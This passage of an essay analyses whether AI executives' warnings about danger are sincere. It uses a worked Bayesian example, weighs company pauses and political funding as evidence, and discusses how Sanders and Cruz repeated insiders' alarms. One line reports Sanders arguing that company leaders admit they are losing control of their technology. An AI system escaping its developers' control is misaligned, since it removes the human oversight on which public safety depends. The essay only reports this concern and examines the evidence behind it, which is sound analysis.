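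The answer is coherent, but it also permits exactly what an executive who cared only about money would do. Coxon believes his former colleagues understand the stakes, but he told Mills there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. Continuing to build is therefore weak evidence for or against an executive's sincerity. If 90% of executives who believed in the danger would keep building, and 99% of those who did not believe in it would too, then seeing an executive keep building should lower a reader's confidence in that executive's sincerity from 50% to about 48%.

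Choices that competition cannot excuse are better evidence of what leaders believe. OpenAI lost time when it paused after the Hugging Face incident while its rivals kept training. Anthropic also lost time when, as VandeHei and Allen report, it decided to delay work on its next model by six weeks. Both decisions are consistent with sincere fear, though a company might also pause to repair its security or avoid a lawsuit. On the other hand, Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's November appeal for limits after backing Leading the Future, one of the political committees formed to support the industry. An executive who wants binding rules could stop funding groups that oppose them without falling behind competitors.

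### What the politicians heard

Sanders uses the company leaders' warnings as a premise of his own argument. Axios reported that when he announced his bill to ban superintelligence, he argued that if the companies' leaders acknowledge they are losing control of their technology, society would be irresponsible to let them continue. This is an argument from testimony against interest. The Hot Air writer, a conservative, relied on warnings from inside the industry that Sanders, a socialist, had quoted from Musk and Gates.

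According to paddo, Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had championed the limit on state AI laws, called Coxon's thread "scary as hell" that autumn. His reaction is more interesting than Sanders's because he had an ideological reason to resist the alarm. But he was reacting to Coxon, not reporting anything he had found out himself.

Politicians who repeat the insiders' warnings therefore add very little evidence for a reader who has already counted those warnings. Even Sanders's earlier warnings, from 2025, relied on AI experts. The politicians add their own judgement that the insiders are believable. One might have expected Sanders to dismiss billionaires' claims about their products as hype, as other people on the left do, so his belief in them carries some weight. But he was still judging the speakers, without access to the models they were describing.
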